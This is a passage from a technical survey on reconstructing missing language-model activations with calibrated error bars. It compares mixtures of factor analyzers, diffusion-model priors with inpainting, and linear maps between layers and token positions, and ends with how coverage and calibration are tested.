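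None of these studies appears to have compared its variances with actual errors on missing coordinates. Even if the variances were perfectly accurate for complete activations, that accuracy wouldn't carry over to incomplete ones, because the encoders estimate p(z | x) and filling gaps requires p(z | x_O). If the complete vector in our example is (2, 0, 2), atom A is certainly active, so an encoder is right to report no uncertainty. Once coordinate 3 is missing, the probability of being active is 90% for atom A and 10% for atom B, and these encoders aren't trained to produce these probabilities.

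### A paired encoder for incomplete images

The closest recent parallel outside language models is vsPAIR, an image method that does train on incomplete observations. Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026) introduce it in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*. It has an ordinary VAE that encodes the damaged observation, a second VAE with a spike-and-slab code that represents the complete image, and a learned map between their codes. To repair an image, the system encodes the observation, maps the result to a sparse code and decodes that code into a complete image. Different random draws give different repairs, and their spread indicates the uncertainty.

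For each entry of the sparse code, the encoder outputs a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a probability ω of being active. Training adds a penalty for every entry:

(ω/2)(σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − ρ)) + ω log(ω/ρ)

where ρ is the prior probability that an entry is active. The first term keeps the slab close to the prior's slab, and it counts less when the entry is probably off. The other two terms are zero when ω = ρ. With ρ = 0.05, raising ω to 0.9 costs about 2.4, so the encoder activates an entry only if this improves the reconstruction enough. Unlike σ in VAEase, ω states a probability that the entry is active.

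Solomon and colleagues tested vsPAIR on CT scans, on inferring the starting state of a heat equation, and on blind inpainting, in which the system isn't told which pixels are damaged. They report competitive reconstructions, with uncertainty concentrated in the image features that the active entries represent. This helps a user see which feature is in doubt, but coverage tests are needed to check whether a stated 90% confidence is right 90% of the time.

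The encoder idea from earlier, training on vectors with hidden coordinates, could be applied to activations by having the encoder predict a distribution over sparse codes instead of a single code. Giving each atom a separate probability would have the same weakness as other factored distributions, because independent draws could activate both A and B, or neither. The encoder could avoid this by drawing the switches one at a time, with each probability depending on the switches already drawn.

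## Modelling the whole distribution of activations

Instead of using a dictionary, one can learn the density p(x), which gives the relative frequency of every possible activation vector, and then condition it on the observed coordinates x_O. The simplest such density is a single Gaussian, but its error bar doesn't change with the observed values. In 2026, two groups fitted more flexible densities to language-model activations, one using a mixture of thousands of Gaussians and the other a diffusion model. Both groups worked with complete vectors, and no one seems to have tested either model on missing activations.

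### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) divides activation space into K overlapping regions, called components. An activation from component k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the center of the region. Here z is not a sparse code but a short list of R independent factors, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and W_k converts them into movements away from the center. The noise is independent across coordinates, with variances on the diagonal of a matrix Ψ. The covariance of the component is therefore C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ, and the density is

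p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k)

where π_k is the share of activations that come from component k and N is the Gaussian density.

Using only a few factors keeps the number of parameters small. With 4,096 coordinates and R = 10, W_k has 40,960 entries, while a full covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries.

To fill in missing coordinates, we split the conditional distribution by component:

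p(x_M | x_O) = Σ_k p(k | x_O) p(x_M | x_O, k)

This gives three steps.

1. Compute the probability of each component from the observed coordinates alone: r_k = π_k N(x_O; μ_k,O, C_k,OO) / Σ_j π_j N(x_O; μ_j,O, C_j,OO).
2. Within each component, apply the single-Gaussian formula to get a mean m_k and a covariance V_k for the missing coordinates.
3. Average the results, weighting each component by r_k.

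In step 1, we can ignore the missing values by deleting the corresponding entries of μ_k and C_k, because the remaining coordinates of a Gaussian are still Gaussian. Filling in zeros instead would favor components whose centers are near zero.

Within a component, the observed coordinates carry information about the missing ones only through z, because the noise is independent. We can therefore estimate z first:

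G_k = (I + W_k,Oᵀ Ψ_O⁻¹ W_k,O)⁻¹

ẑ_k = G_k W_k,Oᵀ Ψ_O⁻¹ (x_O − μ_k,O)

Then m_k = μ_k,M + W_k,M ẑ_k and V_k = W_k,M G_k W_k,Mᵀ + Ψ_M. The matrix to invert has R rows instead of thousands.

### Variance within and between components

Step 3 gives the overall mean m = Σ_k r_k m_k and the covariance

Σ_k r_k V_k + Σ_k r_k (m_k − m)(m_k − m)ᵀ

The first term is the average variance within the components, and the second is the variance between their predictions. For a single coordinate, the mean of the square in component k is V_k + m_k². Averaging this over the components and subtracting m² gives the two terms.

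Suppose two components are equally likely given the reading. One predicts 0 for a missing coordinate and the other predicts 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mixture's mean is 2. Its variance is 5 (1 within components plus 4 between them), so its standard deviation is about 2.2. As with the two atoms earlier, the mean and standard deviation don't show that there are two candidates, so it is better to keep the whole mixture.

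The reading can change this variance. Suppose the only observed coordinate has mean 0 in the first component and 3 in the second, has a standard deviation of 1 in both, and is uncorrelated with the missing coordinate within each component. A reading of 1.5 leaves the components equally likely, and the total variance is 5. A reading of 0 makes the first component 90 times as likely as the second, and the total variance falls to 1.17. A single Gaussian with the same overall means and covariances would give a variance of 2.23 for both readings.

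### What the mixture study measured

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) trained 12 MFAs on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, at two layers of each model. The MFAs had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components of rank 10. They trained each one on 100 million activations, an average of about 3,000 per component in the largest MFAs.

Shafran and colleagues studied interpretability. Some components of their mixture cover a single word, such as "National", in different contexts, while others cover a broad theme such as film genres. A concept like emotion spans several neighboring components. They also tested whether the components help to locate information in the network and to steer its output. One test was to find where Gemma-2-2B represents the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A small MFA trained for this task scored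 80%, compared with 39% for its centers alone and 35% for a single factor analyzer. This suggests that both the region and the position within it carry information, which supports using a mixture.

The test closest to filling gaps was reconstructing complete vectors. The table gives the mean squared error per coordinate. The last column gives the error from replacing each activation with the nearest of 32,000 centers found by a standard clustering method.

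| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1K | MFA, 8K | MFA, 32K | Nearest center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had the lower error in all settings, but in their figures the largest MFA has the lower error at two of the four layers. At layer 8 of Llama, even the nearest center has a lower error than the SAE, so that SAE may fit the layer badly.

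In this test, the MFA computed z from the complete vector. When coordinates are missing, z is less certain, so we should expect larger errors.

### When the mixture is too confident

With thousands of observed coordinates, step 1 usually makes one component almost certain. Suppose each of 500 coordinates favors component 1 over component 2 by 0.02 in log-likelihood. The total is 10, which makes component 1 about 22,000 times as likely. But if the noise in the coordinates is correlated, so that they contain only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, the correct factor is about 7, and component 2 still has a 12% chance of being the right one. Using the factor of 22,000 instead removes almost all of the variance between components from the error bar.

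Ten factors can't capture all the correlations within a region, and the model treats whatever remains as independent noise. This makes its uncertainty estimates wrong for sums of missing activations, which the next layer computes. For example, if 100 missing coordinates each have an error of variance 1, treating the errors as independent gives their sum a standard deviation of 10. If the errors actually have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 33.

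Shafran and colleagues note that an MFA may assign an activation from unfamiliar text to the nearest component even if none fits well. The probabilities r_k add up to 1 even then, so we should check the density p(x_O) instead. If it is much lower than for typical held-out activations with the same gaps, we shouldn't trust the error bar.

### A diffusion model of activations

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a diffusion model that generates realistic activations from random noise without fixed assumptions about the shape of their distribution. Luo, Feng and colleagues used flow matching to train a GLP on one billion residual-stream vectors from a middle layer of Llama 1B, and trained another on activations from Llama 8B.

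Each training step mixes a real activation x with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 this is the real activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the direction from the activation to the noise, ε − x. Training minimizes

mean of ‖u(x_t, t) − (ε − x)‖²

where u is the network's prediction. To generate an activation, we start from noise at t = 1 and repeatedly move to a slightly smaller t′ with

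x_t′ = x_t + (t′ − t) u(x_t, t)

Training on squared error usually produces averages, but generating samples in many steps avoids this. At any step, x_t − t·u is the network's estimate of the clean activation. If a coordinate is 0 or 4 with equal probability, the estimate at t = 1 is 2. As t falls, x_t becomes more consistent with one of the two values, and the estimate moves toward that value. The finished samples therefore almost always lie near 0 or 4 rather than at the average of 2.

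The network is a stack of MLP blocks that handles one token at a time. The versions for Llama 1B have 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, so the largest is bigger than the language model it describes. Training took up to 5.6 days on a single A100, a data-center GPU. Luo and colleagues found that the training loss follows

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^−0.169

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The loss can't reach zero because even a perfect network can't tell exactly which noise it was given, and 0.52 is the estimated floor. Halving the distance to the floor takes about 60 times as much computation. For the largest model, C is about 2 × 10¹⁹ and the formula gives a loss of 0.76.

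To check the generated activations, Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

| Vectors compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| GLP samples, largest model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

On Llama 1B, the distance fell steadily from 0.68 for the smallest GLP to 0.53 for the largest. On Llama 8B, the GLP was closer to the SAE than to the real activations. The measure compares only means and covariances, so samples from a single Gaussian fitted to the activations would score about as well as real ones. It therefore can't show whether the GLP has learned the separate regions and changing variances that motivate using a more flexible model.

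### Adding noise is not the same as hiding coordinates

Luo and colleagues also replaced real activations in Llama 8B with denoised ones. This raised the loss by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for an SAE. On the version trained to follow instructions, the increases were 0.0860 and 0.2224. A later section discusses the limits of using loss increase to judge a reconstruction.

For this test, they mixed the whole vector with noise at t = 0.5 and removed the noise in 20 steps, without hiding any coordinates. Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 1 and is independent of all the others. After mixing, its value still has a correlation of 0.71 with the true one, and the best estimate from it has an error variance of 0.5. If the coordinate were missing, the others could not help predict it, and the error variance would be 1. A low loss increase in this test is therefore no evidence that the GLP can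 predict missing coordinates.

In a recent follow-up, *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained GLPs on activations of ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. Larger networks again produced better samples, and the method again denoised whole vectors. They also compared individual GLP neurons with SAE features as detectors of biological properties. The GLP neurons were better at detecting 110 discrete properties, but 20 SAE features together matched them in most cases. They conclude that the GLP mostly concentrates the same information in fewer units.

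### Filling gaps with a diffusion model

Researchers already use diffusion models to fill in missing parts of images, which they call inpainting. The simplest method needs no new training. Applied to a GLP, it would

1. start from pure noise in all coordinates,
2. take one denoising step to a lower noise level t′,
3. overwrite the observed coordinates with (1 − t′)x_O + t′ε, i.e. their true values plus fresh noise of the right size, and
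4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until t′ = 0, when the observed coordinates equal x_O.

The mean of many runs is the estimate, and their spread is the error bar.

This method, known as replacement, only approximates the conditional distribution. *Geometric Neural Diffusion Processes* (2023) describes it as inexact, and *Diffusion probabilistic modeling of protein backbones in 3D for the motif-scaffolding problem* (2022) proves that a better network can't remove the error.

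The earlier example of two correlated neurons shows how large the error can be. The missing neuron has a correlation of 0.8 with neuron A, which reads 1.5, so the correct estimate is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. We can calculate that, for Gaussian data, replacement with a perfect network and many small steps would give an estimate of about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.77. This happens because the reading is mostly noise in the early steps. At t = 0.9, neuron A contributes a signal of only 0.15, with noise of standard deviation 0.9, so the network moves the missing neuron toward its average. By the time the reading becomes clear, too few steps remain to correct this.

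The error shrinks when many observed neurons carry the same information, because the average of their noisy values becomes clear much earlier. This may be why the method works well on images. It would probably do worst where missing neurons depend on only a few observed ones.

There are several ways to reduce the error:

- RePaint adds some noise back after each step and repeats the step, typically ten times, so that the missing values can adjust to the observed ones. Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, proved that a bias remains even in a very simple case, and proposed a correction that removes it in a linear model.
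- DDNM inserts the observed values into the network's estimate of the clean vector, without noise, before each step. It also works for a log of weighted sums y = Ax, where it replaces the estimate x̂ with x̂ + A⁺(y − Ax̂) and A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A.
- Particle methods run many samples in parallel, copy those that fit the observed values well and drop the others. According to *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023), the result approaches the exact conditional distribution as the number of samples grows.

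*Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (Raj and Esha, 2026) applies such methods to dead cells in a particle detector. The images have 1,536 values, about as many as a small activation vector. Drawing 50 samples for one image, with 8,000 denoising steps each, took 66 seconds with DDNM and 663 seconds with RePaint. Raj and Esha warn that two methods can be equally accurate and still give very different uncertainty estimates, so calibration needs a separate test.

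A GLP's preprocessing wouldn't need to change for inpainting. Luo and colleagues standardize activations with means and standard deviations computed in advance, so a gap doesn't distort the observed values as it does in some SAEs. But no one seems to have published an experiment on inpainting language-model activations with a GLP. The nearest work is the diffusion model that Huang, Zeng and colleagues used for lost packets.

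### Training on the gaps

A diffusion model can also learn to fill gaps directly. During training, we hide some coordinates, add noise only to those, and give the network the observed ones unchanged. This avoids the error of the replacement method, because the network receives the observed coordinates without noise from the first step onward.

*MissPath-FM* (Zhang, 2026) starts the missing values from a rough estimate instead of pure noise. It won 45 of 48 comparisons on incomplete time series. Starting from the estimate helped a lot when the gaps were scattered at random, but could fail completely when a whole block was missing. For activations, the Gaussian estimate would be a natural starting point.

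In *Diffusion Transformers for Imputation*, Ye and Chen (2025) developed a theory of the error bars that such models produce. It covers time series from a Gaussian process, for which the single-Gaussian formula gives the correct conditional distribution. They construct a 95% region by drawing many samples of the missing values and choosing the radius around their mean that contains 95% of the samples.

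They proved that the average distance between the learned and the true conditional distribution shrinks at least as fast as

√(H d² κ_M⁵ κ_O² / n)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training sequences, H is their length and d is the number of values at each time. κ_M is the condition number of the missing values given the observed ones, meaning the ratio between their variances in the most and the least uncertain direction, and κ_O is the same ratio for the observed values. According to this bound, doubling κ_M would require 32 times as much training data for the same guarantee. The shortfall in coverage shrinks with n at the same rate, but is larger when the test data have different readings or gaps from the training data.

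κ_M depends heavily on the pattern of gaps. In sequences of length 96, it was 3 for 16 scattered gaps but 415 for 16 consecutive gaps at the end. Ye and Chen trained models on 100,000 sequences and measured how often the 95% regions contained values drawn from the true conditional distribution.

| Gaps during training | Coverage for a block of 16 | Coverage for the easiest test pattern |
|---|---|---|
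| Scattered | 34.6% | 80.3% |
| Half scattered, half in pairs | 66.2% | 81.5% |
| Equal mix of four patterns, including blocks of 16 | 57.3% | 82.7% |
| Only blocks of 16 | 32.7% | 76.7% |

Mixing the patterns helped, but no regions came close to 95% coverage, even though the data were Gaussian and the training set was large. Coverage also fell from 93% to 78% as the sequences grew from 16 to 128 time steps.

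These results suggest caution with activations, which are less regular than a Gaussian process. In the models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounts for most of the variance, so κ_O would be very large unless we removed that direction first. The theorem also doesn't apply to a GLP with replacement, because the GLP was not trained on activations with gaps.

### Choosing between the two models

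| | Mixture of factor analyzers | GLP with inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the observed values | Exact for the fitted mixture | Approximate, unless one uses very many particles |
| Assumptions | Gaussian regions with about ten factors and independent noise | No fixed shape, but the network must have learned the density well |
| Multiplications per vector | About 0.7 billion | About 3.4 trillion |
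| Error bars | From a formula, and probably too narrow | From the spread of samples, and possibly too narrow or too wide |

The computation figures are rough estimates for Llama 8B with half of the coordinates observed. They assume 32,000 components for the mixture, and 50 samples of 20 steps each for the GLP, which has 3.4 billion parameters. RePaint would multiply the GLP's computation by about ten. The mixture needs some extra computation for each new pattern of gaps, but only once if the log always omits the same neurons.

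The mixture also handles weighted sums exactly, because sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian. We can fit it to incomplete vectors by maximizing p(x_O) instead of p(x), as long as different vectors are missing different entries. The main argument for the GLP is that the true distribution may not resemble a mixture of a few thousand Gaussians. We don't know whether this matters enough to outweigh the GLP's approximate conditioning.

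For now, the mixture is the better starting point. It needs much less compute, and when its error bars are wrong, the cause must be the fitted density, whereas with the GLP it could be either the density or the inpainting method. Shafran and colleagues have released their trained models, so one could test the mixture without new training by hiding coordinates of held-out activations. A direct comparison with the GLP would take more work, because their Llama models describe layers 8 and 22, while the GLP describes layer 15.

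## Missing layers and missing token positions

The methods so far fill gaps within a vector using its observed coordinates. If a log omits a whole layer or token position, the missing vector has no observed coordinates, so we have to estimate it from other layers or positions.

Several studies of language models have predicted one layer's activations from another's and compared the predictions with the true activations, which is a fair test of filling in a missing layer. None checked error bars for the predicted vectors.

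### From one layer to another

Let x_l be the vector at layer l for some token position. The simplest way to estimate the vector at a later layer l′ is a linear map:

x_l′ ≈ A x_l + c

Regression finds the matrix A and offset c that minimize the average squared error over texts for which we have both layers. The resulting estimate is the Gaussian estimate with all of x_l observed.

The map works because of the residual stream. Each layer adds an update to what is already there, so

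x_l′ = x_l + the sum of the updates from layer l + 1 to layer l′

If the updates are small, copying x_l unchanged is a fair estimate. Regression also accounts for the systematic part of the updates. Suppose a coordinate has variance 1 at layer l, and the layers between l and l′ remove 40% of its value and add unrelated information with variance 0.2. Copying explains 36% of the variance at layer l′, while regression, which multiplies the value by 0.6, explains 64%.

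Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted such maps (without the offset) between all pairs of layers in two older language models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and BERT with 24. They fitted the maps on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 3,000 other sentences. The maps explained more variance than copying throughout both networks, and in BERT copying failed completely between most layers.

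They also used the maps to estimate GPT-2's last layer, from which the model computes its next token. Estimates made from early layers gave the same top token as the real last layer in 28% to 45% of cases. At almost every layer, this agreement was over 20 percentage points higher than with copying.

In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) used ridge regression and more data (250,000 tokens) to fit linear maps that predict layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B from up to ten layers earlier. They measured the error along the directions of selected SAE features, at tokens where those features were active. The maps explained over 95% of the variance in many of the layer 10 features when predicting from one to four layers earlier. They did worse over longer distances and at layer 20.

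They then put the predicted vectors into the running model at 5 of 256 positions and measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Across ten layers, the increase in perplexity was 7.1% of the increase caused by setting the vectors to zero, and across fewer than five layers it was below 1.2%.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, found a similar decline with distance in Gemma-2-9B. They also trained SAEs on the part of each layer's activations that the map from an earlier layer fails to predict. We can't encode that part when the layer is missing, but the SAE's dictionary could provide a prior for it. The error bar would then reflect the features those layers tend to add.

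### What the same position can't tell us

Attention limits what these maps can predict. A layer's MLP uses only the vector at the same position, so a sufficiently flexible predictor could learn its output. But attention also uses vectors from earlier positions, and the vector at the current position may contain no information about what attention will add from them.

For example, before the first layer, the vector for the last word of "Madison Square Garden is located in" represents only the word "in" and perhaps its position. In the last layer, the vector at the same position leads the model to predict "New". No map from the first vector alone could produce the second, because the first would be the same if the sentence were about the Eiffel Tower.

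Yom Din and colleagues also replaced individual parts of the network with linear maps, and replacing attention reduced accuracy the least. This result is an average, so attention may still matter at some positions. If attention rarely changes the top token, accuracy can stay high even if the map fails to reproduce attention's effect at the few positions where it changes that token.

If we have the weights and a complete layer at every position, we can run the remaining layers. Without the weights, we could include the vectors at other positions in the regression. Szablewski and Masiak used only the vector at the same position and plan to add others.

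### Predicting backward and filling in between

We can also run the regression backward and estimate an earlier layer from a later one. The studies above only predicted forward, but one of their calculations applies in both directions. Szablewski and Masiak pair weighted sums of one layer with weighted sums of the other so that each pair correlates as strongly as possible. If these correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, no linear map can explain more than

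(ρ₁² + … + ρ_d²) / d

of the variance, after rescaling the target layer so that it varies equally in every direction. A correlation is the same whichever of the two sums we predict, so this ceiling is also the same backward.

Without the rescaling, forward and backward prediction can explain very different fractions of the variance. Suppose a layer receives two independent coordinates with variances 9 and 1, keeps the first, and replaces the second with an unrelated value of variance 9. We can explain 9 of the output's 18 units of variance (50%) from the input, but 9 of the input's 10 units (90%) from the output. The erased coordinate is lost at this position, although attention may have copied it to later ones.

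When we have a layer on each side of the gap, we can use both as the observed part in the Gaussian formula. How much the later layer helps depends on how the updates before and after the missing layer are related. Suppose each update has variance 1 and is unrelated to the earlier layer's vector. If we know only the earlier layer, the error variance is 1. If we know both layers and the two updates are independent, the best estimate is halfway between the observed layers, and the error variance falls to 0.5.

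But *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes neighboring layers whose updates partly oppose each other. If the updates in our example have a correlation of −0.8, the error variance is 0.9, so the later layer barely improves the estimate. The second update undoes most of the first, so the two observed layers can look alike even when the layer between them differs from both.

### Repairing a network after removing layers

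Removing layers makes a language model faster but leaves the next layer with the wrong input. Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, put a linear map in place of the removed layers. They fit the map to the difference between the two layers,

x_l′ − x_l ≈ M x_l

and add M x_l to x_l. Without regularization, this is equivalent to predicting x_l′ directly. With regularization, it moves the estimate toward copying x_l instead of toward zero, which is a better default in a residual stream.

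The map was fitted on 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity is averaged over three text collections, and accuracy over nine sets of questions. Removing layers without a repair is the same as copying.

| Layers removed | Perplexity, copying | Perplexity, linear map | Accuracy, copying | Accuracy, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.5 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
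| 7 of 32 | 2,398 | 27.8 | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| 11 of 32 | 5,828 | 74.0 | 44.7% | 53.9% |

When seven layers are removed, the map recovers most of the lost accuracy, but perplexity is still more than three times that of the intact model. The removed block was chosen because its input and output were similar, so a gap elsewhere could be harder to fill. On Qwen3-14B with 13 of 40 layers removed, the map raised accuracy only from 42.7% to 44.8%, compared with 71.2% for the intact model.

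Mixing coordinates is essential. With seven layers removed, perplexity on one of the text collections rose from 21 to 501 when Yun and colleagues kept only the part of M that corrects each coordinate from its own value. The map gives a single estimate of the missing layer's output, without an error bar.

Some systems create such gaps while generating text because, to save time, they stop processing a token at an early layer once its prediction seems clear. Attention for later tokens may still need information about that token from the skipped layers. *River-LLM* (2026) describes three common remedies: computing the skipped layers, copying the last computed vector into them, or hiding the token from attention in those layers. *Position-Aware Depth Decay Decoding* (2025) warns that errors from copying can spread to later tokens.

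Yom Din and colleagues stopped GPT-2 early and predicted the next token with their linear map instead of copying. This let GPT-2 skip an additional 7.9% of its layers while keeping 95% of its accuracy.

### Error bars for a missing layer

The regression's errors on held-out texts provide a basic error bar. A Bayesian regression can also account for uncertainty about the map itself. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, fit one from each layer to the next, separately for every neuron. They predict the neuron's change y from the previous layer's vector x:

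y = wᵀx + ε

The noise ε has variance σ², and each weight in w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ². If the rows of X are the reference vectors, the posterior covariance of the weights is

Σ = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹

(The paper prints σ² in place of τ², which doesn't match its prior.) For a new vector x\*, the variance of the prediction is

x\*ᵀ Σ x\* + σ²

The first term is epistemic uncertainty about the weights, and the second is the scatter that would remain even if we knew the weights exactly. The first term grows when x\* is unlike the reference vectors. For example, suppose a single input coordinate has 1,000 reference values whose average square is 1, with σ² = 0.36 and τ² = 1. At x\* = 1, the first term adds only 0.0004 to the variance. At x\* = 20, it adds 0.144, which raises the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.71.

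Dakhmouche and colleagues use these regressions to judge whether a model's answers are correct, not to fill in missing layers. They fit one regression on questions the model answered correctly and another on questions it got wrong. For a new answer, they compute how likely the actual activations are under each regression, which requires the later layer's activations.

For Qwen3-8B, a random correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one 82.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% using the model's own confidence. But a classifier using the raw activations also reached 82.9%, so the regressions added almost nothing here. The result is therefore not evidence that the regressions' variances would be good error bars for activations.

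The formula also uses the same scatter σ² for every input, although the error should be larger when attention brings in something new. And because each neuron has its own regression, the method doesn't describe how the errors of different neurons are related, which we need to know to calculate the error in the sums that the next layer computes.

If several layers are missing, we could predict them one after another. The next layer's error covariance is then A C Aᵀ + R, where A is the linear map to that layer, C is the error covariance of the current estimate, and R is the covariance of the new errors. This assumes the new errors are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which attention makes doubtful because information from the same earlier token can arrive at several layers. It is safer to fit a separate map from the last observed layer to each missing one and measure each map's errors directly.

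### From one position to another

When all layers are missing at a token position, we have to reconstruct them from neighboring positions. In a model that generates text, earlier positions contain information about the missing one only if the text makes it predictable. Later positions can contain information from the missing vectors themselves, because attention may have carried it forward.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained linear maps on GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, to predict the last-layer vector up to three positions later from the vector at one position. They then checked whether the predicted vector led to the same token as the real one.

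They compared this with a method that copies the vector into a run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt and lets the model continue from there. The prompt consists of ten vectors that they trained to bring out what the copied vector contains about later tokens.

One position ahead, the linear map from a middle layer was right about 25% of the time, and the trained prompt more than 48%. A table of which token usually follows which was right 20.1% of the time. A vector therefore contains information about the next position that a linear map can't extract. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because only the trained-prompt method receives the actual token at the next position.

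These figures are probably higher than they would be on ordinary text, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The figures also measure agreement on one token, which doesn't require an accurate estimate of the whole vector.

The trained prompt was right 26% of the time when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%. GPT-J's confidence could therefore help set the width of an error bar at a missing position.

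### What we lose by ignoring neighboring tokens

Standard SAEs process each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that their training objective implies a prior in which the codes at different positions are independent:

p(z₁, …, z_T) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_T)

This follows because the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each token, and adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

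Ignoring neighboring positions can make a reconstruction badly wrong. Suppose an atom for "this text is in French" is active at 1% of all positions, always with a weight of 5. If we ignore the neighbors of a missing position, we estimate its weight as 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a French text the true weight is 5, about ten standard deviations away. If the atom is active at both neighboring positions, and 99% of positions with two such neighbors are also active, the estimate becomes 4.95 with the same standard deviation.

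Neighboring activations can also help when only part of a vector is missing. In a spike-and-slab model, we could make each atom's prior probability of being active depend on the codes at nearby positions. Then, if two atoms explain the observed coordinates equally well, we might be able to use the nearby codes to infer which is more likely to be active.

Lubana and colleagues studied complete activations from two language models and found that the activations depend strongly on context. Up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector lay in the space spanned by the vectors of the 500 tokens before it. Finding the combination of those earlier vectors that comes closest to the token's vector requires knowing that vector, so the result doesn't mean that we could predict 80% of the variance of a missing one.

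They also found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the vectors grew over the course of a text. A code with a fixed number of active atoms may therefore be too sparse late in the text.

Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation vector into a part that is predictable from the context and a new part. It models the predictable part with attention over earlier tokens and the new part with an SAE. Both steps use the current vector, so the method can't fill in a missing position without modification.

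The closest result to a forecast comes from a version with only the prediction module, trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B.

| Text | Variance explained by the prediction module alone | Variance explained by the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 29% | 73% |
| Web pages | 40% | 79% |
| Code | 33% | 75% |

If context predicts 29% to 40% of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 77% to 84% of the original, so context would narrow the average error bar by only about a fifth. If the module on its own still uses the current vector, a true forecast, made without that vector, would narrow the error bar even less.

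The benefit probably also depends on the layer. Temporal Feature Analysis worked best in the middle of the network. About 80% of the way through a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next token.

### Where new information arrives

An average error bar is too wide at some positions and too narrow at others, as with code and prose earlier. In the middle of a familiar phrase, the next vector may be easy to predict. When a story moves to a new event or introduces an unexpected name, the earlier vectors can't contain the new information, so the error bar has to be wide.

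Suppose the error variance is 0.1 at nine out of ten positions and 5 at the tenth, where something new appears. The average variance is 0.59, so a single 95% interval for all positions would be about ±1.5 around the estimate. It would contain nearly every true value at the nine predictable positions but only about half of those at the tenth. Overall coverage would still be about 95%, so checking it alone would not reveal that the interval is too narrow where the estimate is least reliable.

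*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) models the last-layer vector at the end of each sentence as following a general trend plus random fluctuations. The size of the fluctuations can depend on the current vector, which is one way to let the uncertainty vary. The paper also notes that the vectors sometimes shift abruptly, so an error bar based only on small, steady changes would be too narrow.

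A simpler option is to use the text, if the log includes it. An improbable token at the missing position suggests that new information arrived there. Without the text, we could use the model's confidence in its next-token prediction at the previous position, if that was recorded. We could group complete reference texts by token probability or by confidence, and estimate a separate error variance for each group.

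## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are right

A 90% interval for a missing activation should contain the true value nine times out of ten. We can check this by hiding some coordinates of complete activations, reconstructing them, and counting how often the intervals contain the true values. No one seems to have published such a count for reconstructed internal activations, so the results below come from other kinds of data or from tests of a network's outputs.

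### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. A method is calibrated if its intervals have coverage q at every stated level q. For example, its 90% intervals should contain 90% of the true values. *Beyond Accuracy* measures miscalibration using the expected calibration error, which is the average of |coverage − q| over the levels q = 0, 0.1, …, 1.

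Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. In the earlier example of a missing neuron that correlates 0.8 with neuron A, we could ignore neuron A and always give the interval 0 ± 1.96. The Gaussian formula gives 1.2 ± 1.18 when neuron A is 1.5. Over many inputs, both methods have 95% coverage, but the formula's intervals are 40% narrower. Comparing sharpness is useful only for methods whose coverage is right.

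Calibration depends on how a method's actual errors compare with its estimates of them, so a method can have a small average error and still be poorly calibrated. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 but the method estimates 0.02, its 95% intervals contain only about 30% of the true values. A method with errors ten times as large is calibrated if it estimates their size correctly.

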